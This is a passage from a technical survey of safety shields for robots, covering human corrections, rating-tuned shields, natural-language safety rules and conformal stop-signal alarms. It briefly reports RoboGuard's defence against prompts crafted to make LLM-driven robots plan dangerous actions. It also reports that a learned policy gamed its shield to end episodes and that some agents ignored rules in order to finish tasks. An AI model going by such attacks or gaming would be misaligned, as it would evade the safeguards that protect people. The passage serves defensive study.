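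The repair may come too late for the current situation. If the policy opened the valve at 93 litres, the level is already at 96 when the program detects the change. The valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could pass 100 litres in that time. Closing the valve early is the only sure way to prevent an overflow, but it breaks the rule that limits wear, so someone has to decide in advance which rule matters more.

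After other changes, the shield can no longer fully enforce the rule. Suppose a leak raises the possible outflow to 2 litres a second, while the open valve may supply only 1. The tank can then lose 1 litre a second whatever the controller does, so no shield can guarantee that it never runs dry. The program can only weaken the rule or call for help.

A repair covers only what the program infers from past observations. A rise of 3 litres in one second does not rule out a rise of 4. The guarantee after a repair therefore holds only if the new model includes everything the environment will do next. Repair also works only if the first violation is visible and harmless enough for the robot to continue.

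### Rules that change during a run

Sometimes the environment behaves as expected but the safety rule changes. An engineer can prepare for this by computing a shield with the changing quantity as a parameter. If the tank's capacity is C litres, the original shield permits opening the valve when the tank holds at most C − 7 litres. That limit is 93 litres for a 100-litre tank and 73 for an 80-litre one, so moving the shield to a smaller tank requires only a new value of C.

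One of Feng and colleagues' experiments has an unknown of this kind. A robot must cross a river at night without falling in, but it does not know where the bridge is and can observe it only from nearby with its lamp on. The shield treats the whole river as forbidden until an observation shows where the robot can cross. With this shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. It never learned the task with a shield that could not update, and without a shield it fell into the river about 326 times during training and occasionally afterwards.

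This is safe because new information only relaxes the rule. If the rule becomes stricter, the robot can already be in a state from which it can no longer comply. For example, an operator might lower the tank's maximum permitted level from 100 to 80 litres when the level is 76 and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. The water could reach 80 litres before the valve is allowed to close, even if the shield adopts the new rule at once.

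Adding a rule can also create a conflict, even if the robot could satisfy each rule alone. For example, a robot might be able to avoid one obstacle only by swerving left and another only by swerving right. Its state is then in the winning region for each obstacle alone, but not for both together. The program therefore cannot combine two existing shields just by keeping the states in both winning regions. It can start from those states, which saves time, but it must keep removing losing states until none remain.

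If the engineer can list all the rules that might apply, the program can treat a change of rule as one of the environment's moves in the safety game. The shield then keeps the robot in states from which it can satisfy whichever rule comes next. For the tank, this would mean staying below 80 litres if the stricter limit could come into force without warning. If the operator gives a minute's notice, the shield can allow the full tank to be used until the notice arrives, provided the controller can lower the level within that minute. The tank would also need a drain, since the outflow may be zero.

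The guarantee still depends on the list of rules being complete and on someone or something reporting each change. Until the report arrives, the shield enforces the old rule. If a person enters a robot's work area and the door sensor fails, the shield may keep allowing speeds that are safe only in an empty room.

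## Shields built from non-experts' corrections after a failure

An engineer cannot list in advance everything that might change in someone's home. A kitchen may have a carpet that traps the robot's wheels, or the ketchup may run out. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked whether non-experts (people with little or no training in programming or robotics) could supply the missing rule after a robot failed, and tested whether the robot could use such rules as shields. This early proof of concept used a small simulated kitchen and a robot that learned by tabular Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that stores one value for each combination of state and action.

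### From a failed action to a shield

The robot first learns a task, such as making a salad, in a training kitchen. Its policy chooses among high-level actions such as "fetch a tomato slice". The researchers assume that the robot can carry out every feasible action, knows all the objects around it, and notices when it has failed. After a failure in a new kitchen, the robot sends online helpers a picture of the kitchen and a list of the actions it has tried. It asks them how it could avoid the failure and complete the task.

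A helper's answer can lead to one of three shields. In the formulas below, δ(s, a) is the state reached by taking action a in state s, and the desired states are all states that nobody has labelled as failures.

The action-refinement shield replaces an action that would fail with the helper's suggestion, c(s, a), which can be a sequence of actions:

```
refine(s, a) = a          if δ(s, a) is a desired state
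               c(s, a)    otherwise
```

For example, if no tomato slices are left, the robot fetches a whole tomato and chops it.

The alternative-item shield keeps the action but changes the object from p to p′ if p is missing, so the robot might fetch almond flour instead of wheat flour:

```
swap(a⟨p⟩) = a⟨p⟩     if p is in the environment
             a⟨p′⟩    otherwise
```

The forbidden-action shield removes every action that leads to a failure state, such as a move onto the carpet:

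```
allowed(s) = { a : δ(s, a) is a desired state }
```

The robot then retrains with its shields on, so that the policy can adapt the rest of its plan. The program applies the formulas only to states the robot visits. This takes less computation than solving a safety game, but the program never checks whether an action that looks harmless now could trap the robot later.

### Retraining in a changed kitchen

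Van Waveren and colleagues tested one shield of each kind, using correct rules from their user study.

| Task | What changed | Correct rule | Retraining with the shield | Retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a salad | No tomato slices | Fetch a tomato and chop it | Converged about 30% faster | Converged, with more negative rewards |
| Bake a cake | No wheat flour | Use almond flour | Converged after 104 episodes on average | Did not reliably learn the task in 500 episodes |
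| Deliver coffee | A carpet that traps the robot | Never move onto carpet | Converged after 24 episodes on average | Did not learn the task |

The comparison favours the shields somewhat. The researchers allowed little random exploration during retraining because they wanted to repair the policy without lengthy retraining. In the coffee task, the unshielded robot also had no particular reason to avoid the carpet, since the penalty per step was no higher when it was stuck than when it was moving. When the researchers added a penalty for the carpet, the unshielded robot learned the task too, although it needed 25% more episodes than the shielded one. Much of the shield's advantage there came from information that an expert could also have put into the reward, though a non-expert usually cannot edit a reward function.

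Even 104 cake-baking episodes would be a lot to run in a real kitchen. A household robot would therefore probably have to retrain in a simulation of the changed kitchen, and someone would have to build that simulation.

### Whether people could find the rule

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. After a pilot with 18 people, they added an animation of the robot getting stuck, because the still picture was hard to understand. They also added two example rules, one about opening closed doors and one about staying within Wi-Fi range.

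The final study had 28 participants, most with little or no programming experience. Each participant explained why the robot had failed in each of the three tasks and proposed a general rule in plain language. Two of the researchers judged the answers.

| Task | Understood the failure | Gave a usable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | 82% | 61% |

Seventeen of the 28 participants (61%) understood all three failures, and two understood none. On average, 77% of the explanations were correct. The paper reports an average of 67% for usable rules, but the three figures in the table average 64%. With a sample this small, a measured rate of 61% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 76%.

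The gap between understanding the failure and fixing it was widest in the coffee task. Most participants saw that the robot was stuck on a carpet, but fewer turned this into a rule that would work again. Participants also tried to build their rules from visual programming blocks, and even those with correct written answers struggled.

A companion paper, *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures* (Van Waveren, 2022), points out that helpers also need to know which actions and items are available. For example, someone who doesn't know that the robot can chop will not suggest chopping.

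*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay et al., 2026) measured this effect in an online game with 240 participants. People read a robot's request for help and tried to carry it out, for example by connecting two of the robot's parts. Those who could see labels and other reference information succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who could not. In a separate experiment where language models wrote the requests, the rates were 73.9% and 57.5%. In the repair task, people without labels did better when the request described a part's shape and colour as well as naming it.

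A helper who can only explain the failure may still be useful. *LEAF* (2026) tested AI agents that control simulated robots and can retry a failed task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 repaired 5 of 15 failures when it was told only that the attempt had failed, and 8 when it also received a measurement of the error. When it was also told the hidden physical cause, it repaired 14. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a current robot agent might need a person to point out the carpet more than to write the rule about it. People in the KTH study were also better at explaining the failure than at writing the rule.

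### Voting and clustering

Van Waveren and colleagues suggest majority voting as a way to select correct answers. If five people answer independently and each is right 61% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

```
10 × 0.61³ × 0.39² + 5 × 0.61⁴ × 0.39 + 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.70
```

A vote among five people raises the success rate only from 61% to about 70%. On the salad task, it would raise the rate from 71% to about 85%. Reaching 95% from 61% would take more than 50 people.

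This calculation assumes that a rule needs an outright majority to win. If every wrong answer were different, two matching correct answers would be enough, and five people would choose a correct rule about 92% of the time. But people who see the same picture of the kitchen are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If most of them share a misunderstanding, asking more people makes the wrong rule more likely to win.

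Voting also requires a program to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The researchers counted the words in each answer, calculated how similar the counts were, and grouped similar answers. This method accepted 52 of the 55 correct answers, but also 11 of the 29 wrong ones. About one in six accepted answers was wrong, compared with about one in three before filtering.

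Word counts are a crude measure of meaning. "Never move onto the carpet" and "always move onto the carpet" share four of their five words, so their similarity score is 0.8 out of 1, even though one is the correct rule and the other is its opposite. That is higher than the average similarity among correct answers in the study, which was 0.60 to 0.65. Some wrong answers about the coffee task also formed their own clusters because several people had copied parts of the instructions. A current language model would probably compare meanings much better, but it could not detect a mistake that most of the helpers shared.

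### Endless loops and a rule for one layout

The researchers also built shields from wrong answers. Most of these answers used actions the robot did not have, so only one per task could be implemented.

In the salad task, the wrong rule was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were no tomato slices, so the second action failed and triggered the shield again, which sent the robot back to the plate in an endless loop. The wrong rule for the cake task caused the same kind of loop because it ended with fetching wheat flour, which was also missing.

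Retraining did not solve the problem. In the salad task, triggering the shield ended the episode and took only one time step, while looking for a real solution took many, so the policy learned to trigger the shield. A large penalty for the correction prevented this, but an expert had to add the penalty.

The wrong rule in the coffee task was harder to spot. It made the robot avoid the failure by moving one tile down, one right and one up. The first detour took the robot onto the carpet again, which triggered the shield a second time. The second detour happened to end at the delivery point. Learning converged faster with this shield than with the correct one, and the robot earned a higher reward. But the rule fits only that arrangement of tiles, and in a larger kitchen it could take the robot further from its goal.

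The reward was high partly because the researchers counted each three-move detour as a single move, with a penalty of 0.04 points. The total penalty for the two detours was therefore 0.08 points, when counting all six moves would have made it 0.24. Even with fair counting, a good score in one kitchen would not show that the rule works in others.

Van Waveren and colleagues suggest counting consecutive overrides to detect loops and testing each new shield in a range of scenarios. The count would quickly expose the salad and cake rules. The coffee rule needed only two overrides in a row, so probably only the tests in other layouts would catch it.

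Newer systems have similar problems. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), people taught a system a shared physical activity and then corrected the program it wrote. For 7 of the 20 participants, feedback improved neither the correctness nor the completeness of the program. In four of those cases, the repaired program waited for a condition that never came true. One participant ended with "Okay, we can stop here", and the language model treated this as an instruction and cut the program short. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) found that a correction can fix a robot's behaviour immediately, but a later change in the environment can expose a new mismatch with what the user wants.

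### What the three shields guarantee

The companion paper claims that the shields "ensure that the robot does not enter failure states". This was true of the correct rules in the experiments, but as a general guarantee it holds only for the forbidden-action shield under certain conditions.

If the robot starts in a desired state, δ correctly predicts the result of every action, and at least one action is always allowed, then by induction the robot never enters a failure state. The robot in the coffee task always has an allowed action because it can go back to the tile it came from. A robot that needs two tiles to stop could reach a state where no action is allowed, because the shield looks only one step ahead.

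The labels also have to be complete. If the robot can get stuck on a bath mat but the helper mentioned only carpets, the shield will let it drive onto the mat.

The action-refinement shield has no such guarantee, even with complete labels and a perfect δ, because it checks where the policy's action leads but not where the helper's suggestion leads. In the study, for example, the shield moved the robot onto the carpet when it used the wrong coffee rule. By contrast, the post-shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* chooses its replacement only from actions it has already found to be safe.

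Such a check would be simple to add. Before carrying out a suggested sequence, the program could use δ to predict the state after each action, and reject the sequence if any predicted state is a failure. The check would have rejected all three wrong rules in the study, because two of them ended with an action that was bound to fail and the third crossed the carpet.

The alternative-item shield checks whether the original item is missing, but not whether the replacement is available or suitable. If the almond flour has run out too, the action fails. If the person who will eat the cake is allergic to nuts, the shield still substitutes almond flour, as designed, and the cake is unsafe for that person.

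The shields can also conflict when combined. In the published algorithm, the robot first chooses from the allowed actions, and the other two shields then modify its choice. A suggested replacement can therefore bring back an action that the forbidden-action shield had just removed. Applying the forbidden-action shield last, to every step of the replacement, would prevent this.

### Keeping an expert's rule underneath

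A stronger solution is to give the robot a fixed safety rule written by an expert and, after each correction, compute a new shield by solving the game for the expert's and non-expert's rules together. If the abstraction is correct, every run under the new shield satisfies both rules, so a wrong rule from the non-expert can make the robot slow or useless but cannot make it break the expert's rule.

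Suppose the expert's rule forbids the robot to use a knife while a child is within reach. A helper who sees only a picture of the missing tomato slices suggests chopping a tomato. Under the original action-refinement shield, the robot would start chopping at once. The recomputed shield would allow chopping only in states where the robot could put the knife away before a child came within reach.

If the helper's rule conflicts with the expert's, the program will find no shield that enforces both. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible. Here the program should keep the expert's rule, drop the helper's, and ask someone else.

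Recomputing the shield would not catch every mistake. A robot could fetch plates forever without breaking rules that only forbid actions, so the expert also has to require progress, for example by setting a deadline for the salad. With a deadline, the program would reject the wrong salad rule before the robot tried it, because that rule cannot succeed. But the program would accept a detour that avoids the carpet in one kitchen, because the detour satisfies both rules in the model of that kitchen.

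The abstraction may also be out of date. If the expert's model assumes that the robot can leave any tile it enters, the failure on the carpet has shown that this assumption is wrong. The helper's comment then contains both a rule and a fact about how the robot moves, and someone has to add that fact to the model before the program solves the game again.

Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues used a simpler version of this layered design in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023). Their shield first rules out actions that lead to an unsafe state. It then carries out the user's preferred action only if that action remains and the robot expects it to earn at least as much reward as the robot's own choice. The 26 participants chose from four preferences, such as passing obstacles clockwise, and watched a real robot learn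 to navigate a grid. They found it easier to understand why the robot moved as it did when it followed their preferences than when it only explained its actions. The study measured people's impressions and did not test the safety layer against wrong or dangerous preferences.

### Tuning a shield from ratings

A person can also help adjust a shield before anything has gone wrong. *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022), another early study from KTH, argues that formally verified shields usually restrict a robot too much because they assume the environment will act as an adversary. The study aims for behaviour that people perceive as safe and that is as cautious as they want.

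The shield has an adjustable parameter θ, such as the minimum distance between the robot and a person. An inner loop trains policies with the shield on. An outer loop shows people examples of the resulting behaviour, collects their ratings and updates θ. The two loops repeat until θ settles.

*Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022), a lecture by one of the researchers, gives the formulas for using people's safety ratings to estimate the right value of θ. The program represents people's opinion about this value as a normal distribution with mean μ. It converts a rating of "fine" to μ, "very unsafe" to μ − |H|d/2 and "very safe" to μ + |H|d/2, with the other ratings in between. |H| is the number of points on the rating scale, and d sets the size of the adjustment. The mean and variance of the converted ratings then define a new distribution. A minimum variance prevents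 a few identical ratings from making this distribution too narrow.

These signs are correct when lower values of θ are safer, as with a limit on engine power. If θ is a minimum distance, "very unsafe" has to raise it instead.

The program also keeps a normal distribution for the shield's own parameter, with mean m and variance v. It draws n samples from the distribution of opinion and combines them with the shield's distribution by Bayes' rule:

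```
new v = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/v)
new m = (new v) × (m/v + n·x̄/σ²)
```

Here x̄ is the mean of the samples and σ² is the variance assumed for each one. Suppose θ is the maximum engine power, the shield's distribution has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and four samples, each with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1, have a mean of 0.8. The new mean is 0.84, and the new standard deviation is about 0.045. The new mean is closer to 0.8 than to 1.0 because the four samples together have four times the precision of the prior estimate.

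In these formulas, n is the number of samples the program draws, not the number of people who gave ratings. With 100 samples, the mean would be 0.802 and the standard deviation only 0.01, even if all the ratings came from three people. A narrow distribution therefore shows that the calculation has converged, but it doesn't show that many people agree or that the value is safe.

### Tests in a lander and among pedestrians

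The first test used Lunar Lander, the simulation from the STAR shield experiments. The safety rule was that the spacecraft should use at most 85% of its main engine's power, and the shield limited the power to a parameter, θ. Simulated raters provided the feedback. The parameter converged to the best value, and the shield improved learning compared with no shield.

The researchers then made the ratings increasingly random. Even with 50% randomness, the parameter converged, but this took more episodes, as expected, because random errors cancel out over many ratings. A bias that all the raters share would remain. For example, if everyone underestimates the distance a robot needs to stop, the parameter settles at a distance that is too short.

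In the second test, a simulated mobile robot had to reach a goal without running into people, and θ set its minimum distance from them. Marta and colleagues ran two user studies with this task and report that the method converged to policies that people perceived as safe. They also found that the method could collect feedback on several policies at once.

### Feeling safe and being safe

In *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a lecture in the same KTH course as Pek's, Linard (2022) distinguishes objective safety, which depends on what happens in the real world, from perceived safety, a person's own sense of the risk. Accident counts measure objective safety, while questionnaires and observations of people's behaviour measure perceived safety. Linard warns that people's survey answers do not always match their behaviour.

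Marta and colleagues' shield can enforce its minimum distance, but ratings alone cannot show that the distance is long enough for the robot to stop. The robot in the earlier braking example needs 0.7 metres to stop from 2 m/s. If people watching it in simulation feel comfortable with a gap of 0.5 metres, a shield tuned to their ratings lets the robot get too close to stop in time.

An engineer can avoid this by treating the physical limit as a minimum:

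```
distance used = max(distance people want, distance needed to stop)
```

People's ratings can make the robot stay farther away than its stopping distance, but never closer. If the stopping distance is 0.7 metres, the shield keeps 0.7 metres when people want 0.5, and 2 metres when they want 2. The stopping distance still has to allow for approaching people and slippery floors.

Studies should also measure the two kinds of safety separately. *Safety with Agency* did this with its driving filter, counting collisions and other failures per minute and asking drivers how trustworthy and predictable they found the filter.

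*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of collecting feedback on how close a robot came to people in virtual reality. Feedback that people volunteered reflected their sense of safety better than feedback the system requested. Marta and colleagues' outer loop decides when to ask for feedback, so it may miss some of what people feel. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback, published between 2020 and 2025. Most had fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured perceived safety.

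Two other methods address different weaknesses of tuning by ratings. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) adjusts a probabilistic safety condition in response to ordinary comments such as "Reduce speed, it felt unsafe". *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) learns a safety constraint from the direction in which people steer the robot. If no constraint of the assumed form fits their feedback, the method reports this, whereas a shield with a single parameter might end up with a poor constraint.

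### Corrections without shields

Some recent systems use people's corrections to change the robot's behavior but don't build shields from those corrections. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) collected comments from 20 people, seven of whom had no robotics experience, and grouped the comments into a "skillbook" for use in new tasks. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) stores each correction in a skill file and writes a new policy. Its user study was designed to test whether corrections from one task, such as placing a cup upright on a table, reduce failures in a similar one.

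*OopsieRecover* (2026) steers a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while an established method for learning from human interventions reached 28% after three times as many. Steering is much more efficient than retraining for dozens of episodes, and the policies are far more capable than the one in the KTH kitchen. But a high success rate does not guarantee safety, because a correction that helps the robot complete the task can still lead it into a dangerous state.

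The people in the skillbook study could also interrupt the robot at any time. This matters for safety because a robot that asks for help only when it detects a failure will not report a near miss it did not detect. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) notes that methods that let a person start the recovery or intervene are still rare.

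Marta's later research also moved towards learning rewards. The doctoral thesis *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Marta, 2025) uses shields for safety, and its other methods learn what the robot should aim for from people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

*CarryOn* (2026) pairs personalised assistance with a separate geometric shield that checks the robot's movements. In simulated tests with one vision-language-action model, safety violations occurred in 17.2% of episodes with this shield, compared with 42.0% with an earlier one. The robot completed its task without a violation in only 14.8% of episodes, up from 12.3%.

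## Safety rules from everyday language and stop signals

Participants in the KTH kitchen study could often write a correct rule in plain language but struggled to build the same rule from programming blocks. Newer systems let people skip the programming. Some accept rules written in plain language, and others need only a stop signal.

Suppose someone tells a cleaning robot to "keep away from the spill". The robot first has to translate the sentence into a constraint, such as a minimum distance of half a metre from any spill. It then has to find the spill in its camera images and mark it on a map. Finally, a shield has to keep the robot out of the marked area. The usual safety proof covers only this last step and assumes the marked area is correct. If the software puts the spill a metre from its true position, the shield may let the robot drive into the real one.

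Errors in translation and perception compound, even with a perfect shield. If the translation is right 95% of the time and the camera software finds the spill 95% of the time, the robot follows the spoken rule only about 90% of the time, assuming the two errors are independent.

### Translating the sentence

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, use a language model to turn instructions into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object concerned, a buffer distance, and limits on forward and turning speed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" supplies an object and a distance, while "move slowly near the sofa" calls for a speed limit. With a vague instruction such as "be quiet around the bed", the model has to choose the numbers itself. The researchers prompt the model to ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another.

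The researchers gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is a much safer failure than producing a wrong rule. But 12 instructions are a small sample, and the true share of instructions that the model gets wrong could still be as high as about 22%.

This form has no field for order, so it can't express a rule such as "enter the living room before the bathroom", but temporal logic can. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate such rules into temporal logic formulas and blocked any action that would violate one. In simulated household tasks, the robot agent obeyed its rules in 84% of runs when the rules concerned only the order of rooms, and in 94% when they also covered objects. Both figures rose to 100% once experts had verified the formulas,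 so the violations had come from bad translations. Those translations also made some tasks impossible. Task success was 76% and 88% with the unchecked formulas and 98% with the verified ones.

Most households have no one who can check formulas, but *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) offers a statistical alternative. It splits the translation into a series of questions for a language model and uses conformal prediction to detect uncertain answers, which it sends to a second model and, if necessary, to the user. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds an accept-or-abstain test to any translator and limits the rate of wrong formulas. Translation can therefore have a guarantee too, but it is only statistical and does not cover whether the robot will find the spill.

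Other systems don't let users set the rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, whose designers write fixed rules in English, such as "do not physically harm anyone". A language model then converts these rules into temporal logic for the robot's current surroundings. The model never receives the user's request, which makes it harder for a malicious user to get it to drop a rule.

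In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) go further and write the formulas for the safety rules by hand. They use everyday language only to command a simulated four-legged robot, with instructions such as "Trot slowly and turn left." A language model turns each command into a 17-bit code for the robot's gait, speed, turning and posture. A mistranslated command can therefore send the robot the wrong way but cannot change the safety rules.

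A robot can also infer safety rules from camera images. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORE that does this with a vision-language model. If the model recognises a wet-floor sign, it can conclude that the area around the sign is dangerous. This method covers hazards that people didn't think to mention, but it relies on rules that no one has confirmed.

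### Finding the spill

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an object detector to draw a box around whatever the user describes. The program then uses a depth camera to project the box onto the floor plan.

In a simulated home gym, the size of the area marked as forbidden depended heavily on the user's wording. When the user asked the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the marked area was 0.83 times the size of the true one. For "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the size and covered most of the room. The larger area is safe but may leave the robot nowhere to go. The smaller one omits at least 17% of the forbidden floor, so the shield won't stop the robot from entering that part. Santos and colleagues explain that they marked only the parts near the robot, and they found that missing distant parts had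 little effect on its behaviour.

Feng and colleagues draw tighter boundaries by combining software that recognises objects from words with software that traces their outlines accurately. They tested each instruction in five simulated runs of up to 35 seconds.

| Kind of rule | Example | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out | Avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 10% |
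| Do not go beneath | Avoid going beneath the table | 100% | 8% |
| Keep a distance | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 20% |
| Slow down | Move slowly near the sofa | 93% | 3% |
| Combined | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 20% |
| Implied danger | Fruits can fall from the trees | 100% | 40% |

The robot broke a rule in only about three of the 110 runs. It more often failed to reach its goal, because the software had marked too much floor as off-limits or the filter kept overriding the planner. When the researchers used Santos and colleagues' object detection method instead, the robot obeyed the keep-out rules in 70% of runs, and oversized boxes caused time-outs in 45%. All these runs had noise-free cameras and exact positions, so a real home would probably produce more errors.

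RoboGuard gets information about its surroundings from a map of known objects and places. If a person is missing from the map, the rule against harming people produces no constraint about that person. In one test on a real robot, the system let the robot explore until its map included a person, and only then generated the formula "never go to the person". Its designers acknowledge that a badly wrong map would lead to wrong formulas.

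CORE's guarantee accounts for detection errors. It divides the floor into cells and counts how many camera readings marked each cell as safe or unsafe. A cell with eight safe readings and two unsafe ones gets an 80% probability of being safe, and the robot may enter only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The guarantee also needs a lower limit on the chance of detecting a hazard from each relative position. If each image independently revealed a spill with 80% probability, five images would all miss it only 0.03% of the time. But glare that hides the spill in one image will probably hide it in the next. CORE therefore uses a cautious detection probability and sets aside part of the allowed risk for scenes where the model cannot recognise the danger. It also assumes that the robot detects every hazard before entering it. A clear puddle that the robot detects only once it is standing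 in it violates this assumption.

### What the shield can prove

Santos and colleagues enforce the marked area with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives the strongest form of guarantee among the language-updated filters described here. The robot stays out of the area if disturbances remain within their limits and the filter has finished updating. In one simulated test, the update took three seconds, long enough for the robot to travel three metres at the simulation's top speed of 1 m/s. An instruction given 12 seconds into the run came too late, so the filter could only drive the robot out of the forbidden area as quickly as possible.

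CORE uses a control barrier function based on the distance to the nearest unsafe cell. CORE argues that the shield always has an acceptable command because the robot can stop. The argument holds for a robot that halts the moment it receives a zero-speed command, but not for one that needs room to brake, like the robot in the earlier wall example.

Feng and colleagues' filter samples possible command sequences and simulates them over a short horizon. They state that this does not formally guarantee continued safety, so even the enforcement step is unproven. They rely on the robot's ability to stop within a few steps.

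Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, also give up the proof to gain speed and generality. They train one reachability filter that takes the wording of the rule as an input, along with the camera images, so a new rule requires no new calculation. The filter reduced violations in three robot-arm tasks and partly worked for rules it was not trained on. But the network learns what a rule such as "do not touch the mug" means from examples, so it can be wrong about a new object, and there is no separate constraint for a person to inspect.

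### When a wish conflicts with a rule

RoboGuard gives its fixed rules priority over the user's wishes. It translates the proposed plan into temporal logic and runs it through an automaton built from the safety formula. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. If not, the algorithm returns only the safety formula. The published algorithm therefore discards a whole ten-step plan if one step is forbidden, although the designers describe it as following the user's preferences as far as possible.

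In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of prompts designed to produce dangerous plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attacker could see the system's internal state. The robot could still carry out all the harmless tasks. The designers attribute the remaining failures to faulty formulas written by the language model, since the logical check is exact. In a separate test, telling the model to write formulas without first reasoning through each rule raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

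Rodríguez and Sánchez's shield replaces a single action instead of the whole plan. If the user says "Gallop forward quickly" on slippery ground, the shield might choose a trot at moderate speed, and a second language model explains why. In 480 simulated runs with human commands, the robot broke the rules 495 times without the shield and never with it. Each check took about a tenth of a millisecond.

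Odd commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo" did not defeat the shield either, because the translation always produces a valid code for it to check. The zero violations confirm that the software enforces its formulas in the simulator, but not that the formulas prevent falls on real ground, where the terrain sensor may be wrong. Rodríguez and Sánchez have not tested the shield on a physical robot yet.

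Explanations can also reduce conflicts. When a language model planned the robot's movements, telling it why each override happened cut repeated unsafe proposals by about 59%. Yang and colleagues' system likewise tells the agent which rule it was about to break and asks for another action. In three tests where the task contradicted a rule, the system gave up the task without breaking the rule. Agents that had the rules only in their instructions tried to complete the task anyway.

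The navigation systems of Feng and colleagues and Santos and colleagues avoid one kind of conflict by letting spoken rules only add to the forbidden area, so a user cannot give the robot permission to drive into a wall. A rule added during a run may still trap a moving robot, for example between a spill and a wall. In the formula that Santos and colleagues use, the forbidden area also never shrinks, so the robot would keep avoiding a spill after someone had mopped it up. A practical system would need to let users withdraw their own rules but not the designer's.

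### Calibrating an alarm on stop signals

Some dangers are hard to put into words. For example, a person may know when to stop a drone without being able to say exactly how it should fly around a ladder. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) turns such stop signals into an alarm that misses at most a chosen fraction of the policy's errors.

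A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The program saves the state at that moment, which the researchers call an error state. With N error states and a permitted miss rate of ε, it sets the alarm as follows:

```
αᵢ = distance from error state i to the nearest other error state
k  = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up
r  = the k-th smallest of α₁, …, α_N
alert if the current state is within r of any error state
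```

For 25 errors and a miss rate of 20%, k is 21, so r is the 21st smallest of the 25 distances. Feldman and colleagues prove that

```
P(no alert during the run | the person would stop the run) ≤ ε
```

The proof applies the ranking argument behind conformal prediction to each error's distance from the nearest other error. Including the new error could only shorten the old distances, so leaving it out can make r larger but never smaller. The program can therefore calculate r in advance and use every error to both define and calibrate the danger zone. Every unsafe run ends in an error state, so a run can be unsafe without an alarm only if the alarm fails to sound in that state, which happens with probability at most ε.

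The distance can be any measure of how different two states are. The bound holds even with a poor measure, but there will be more false alarms. In practice, Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, so that the alarm is less likely to sound in places where the robot has often been safe.

The lowest miss rate that the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). The table shows what this means for the three experiments.

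| Task | How the researchers labelled errors | Error states | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone with unknown obstacles | Collisions in simulation | 25 | 3.8% |
| Simulated drone flying through a gate using camera images | One researcher stopped 45 of 200 runs | 30 per test | 3.2% |
| Real drone in a cluttered room | One researcher stopped 52 of 100 simulated runs | 52 | 1.9% |

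A miss rate of 1% would require collecting 99 errors. If the policy failed once in 100 runs, someone would have to watch about 9,900 runs to get that many.

In the gate task, the researchers compressed each image into 400 numbers and repeated the test with 20 random splits of the data. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit with all four compression methods. The theorem limits only this average, so the miss rate of an alarm built from a single set of 30 errors may exceed the limit.

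Many failure detectors limit false alarms instead. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its detector on successful runs, which limits the chance of an alarm in a new successful run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that this kind of calibration does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a way to test whether an alarm threshold keeps both false alarms and failures that occur before any alarm within set limits.

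That last measure accounts for timing, but the theorem of Feldman and colleagues does not. Under the theorem, an alert that comes just when the person would have stopped the robot counts as a success, even if the robot needs another metre to stop.

### When future errors are different

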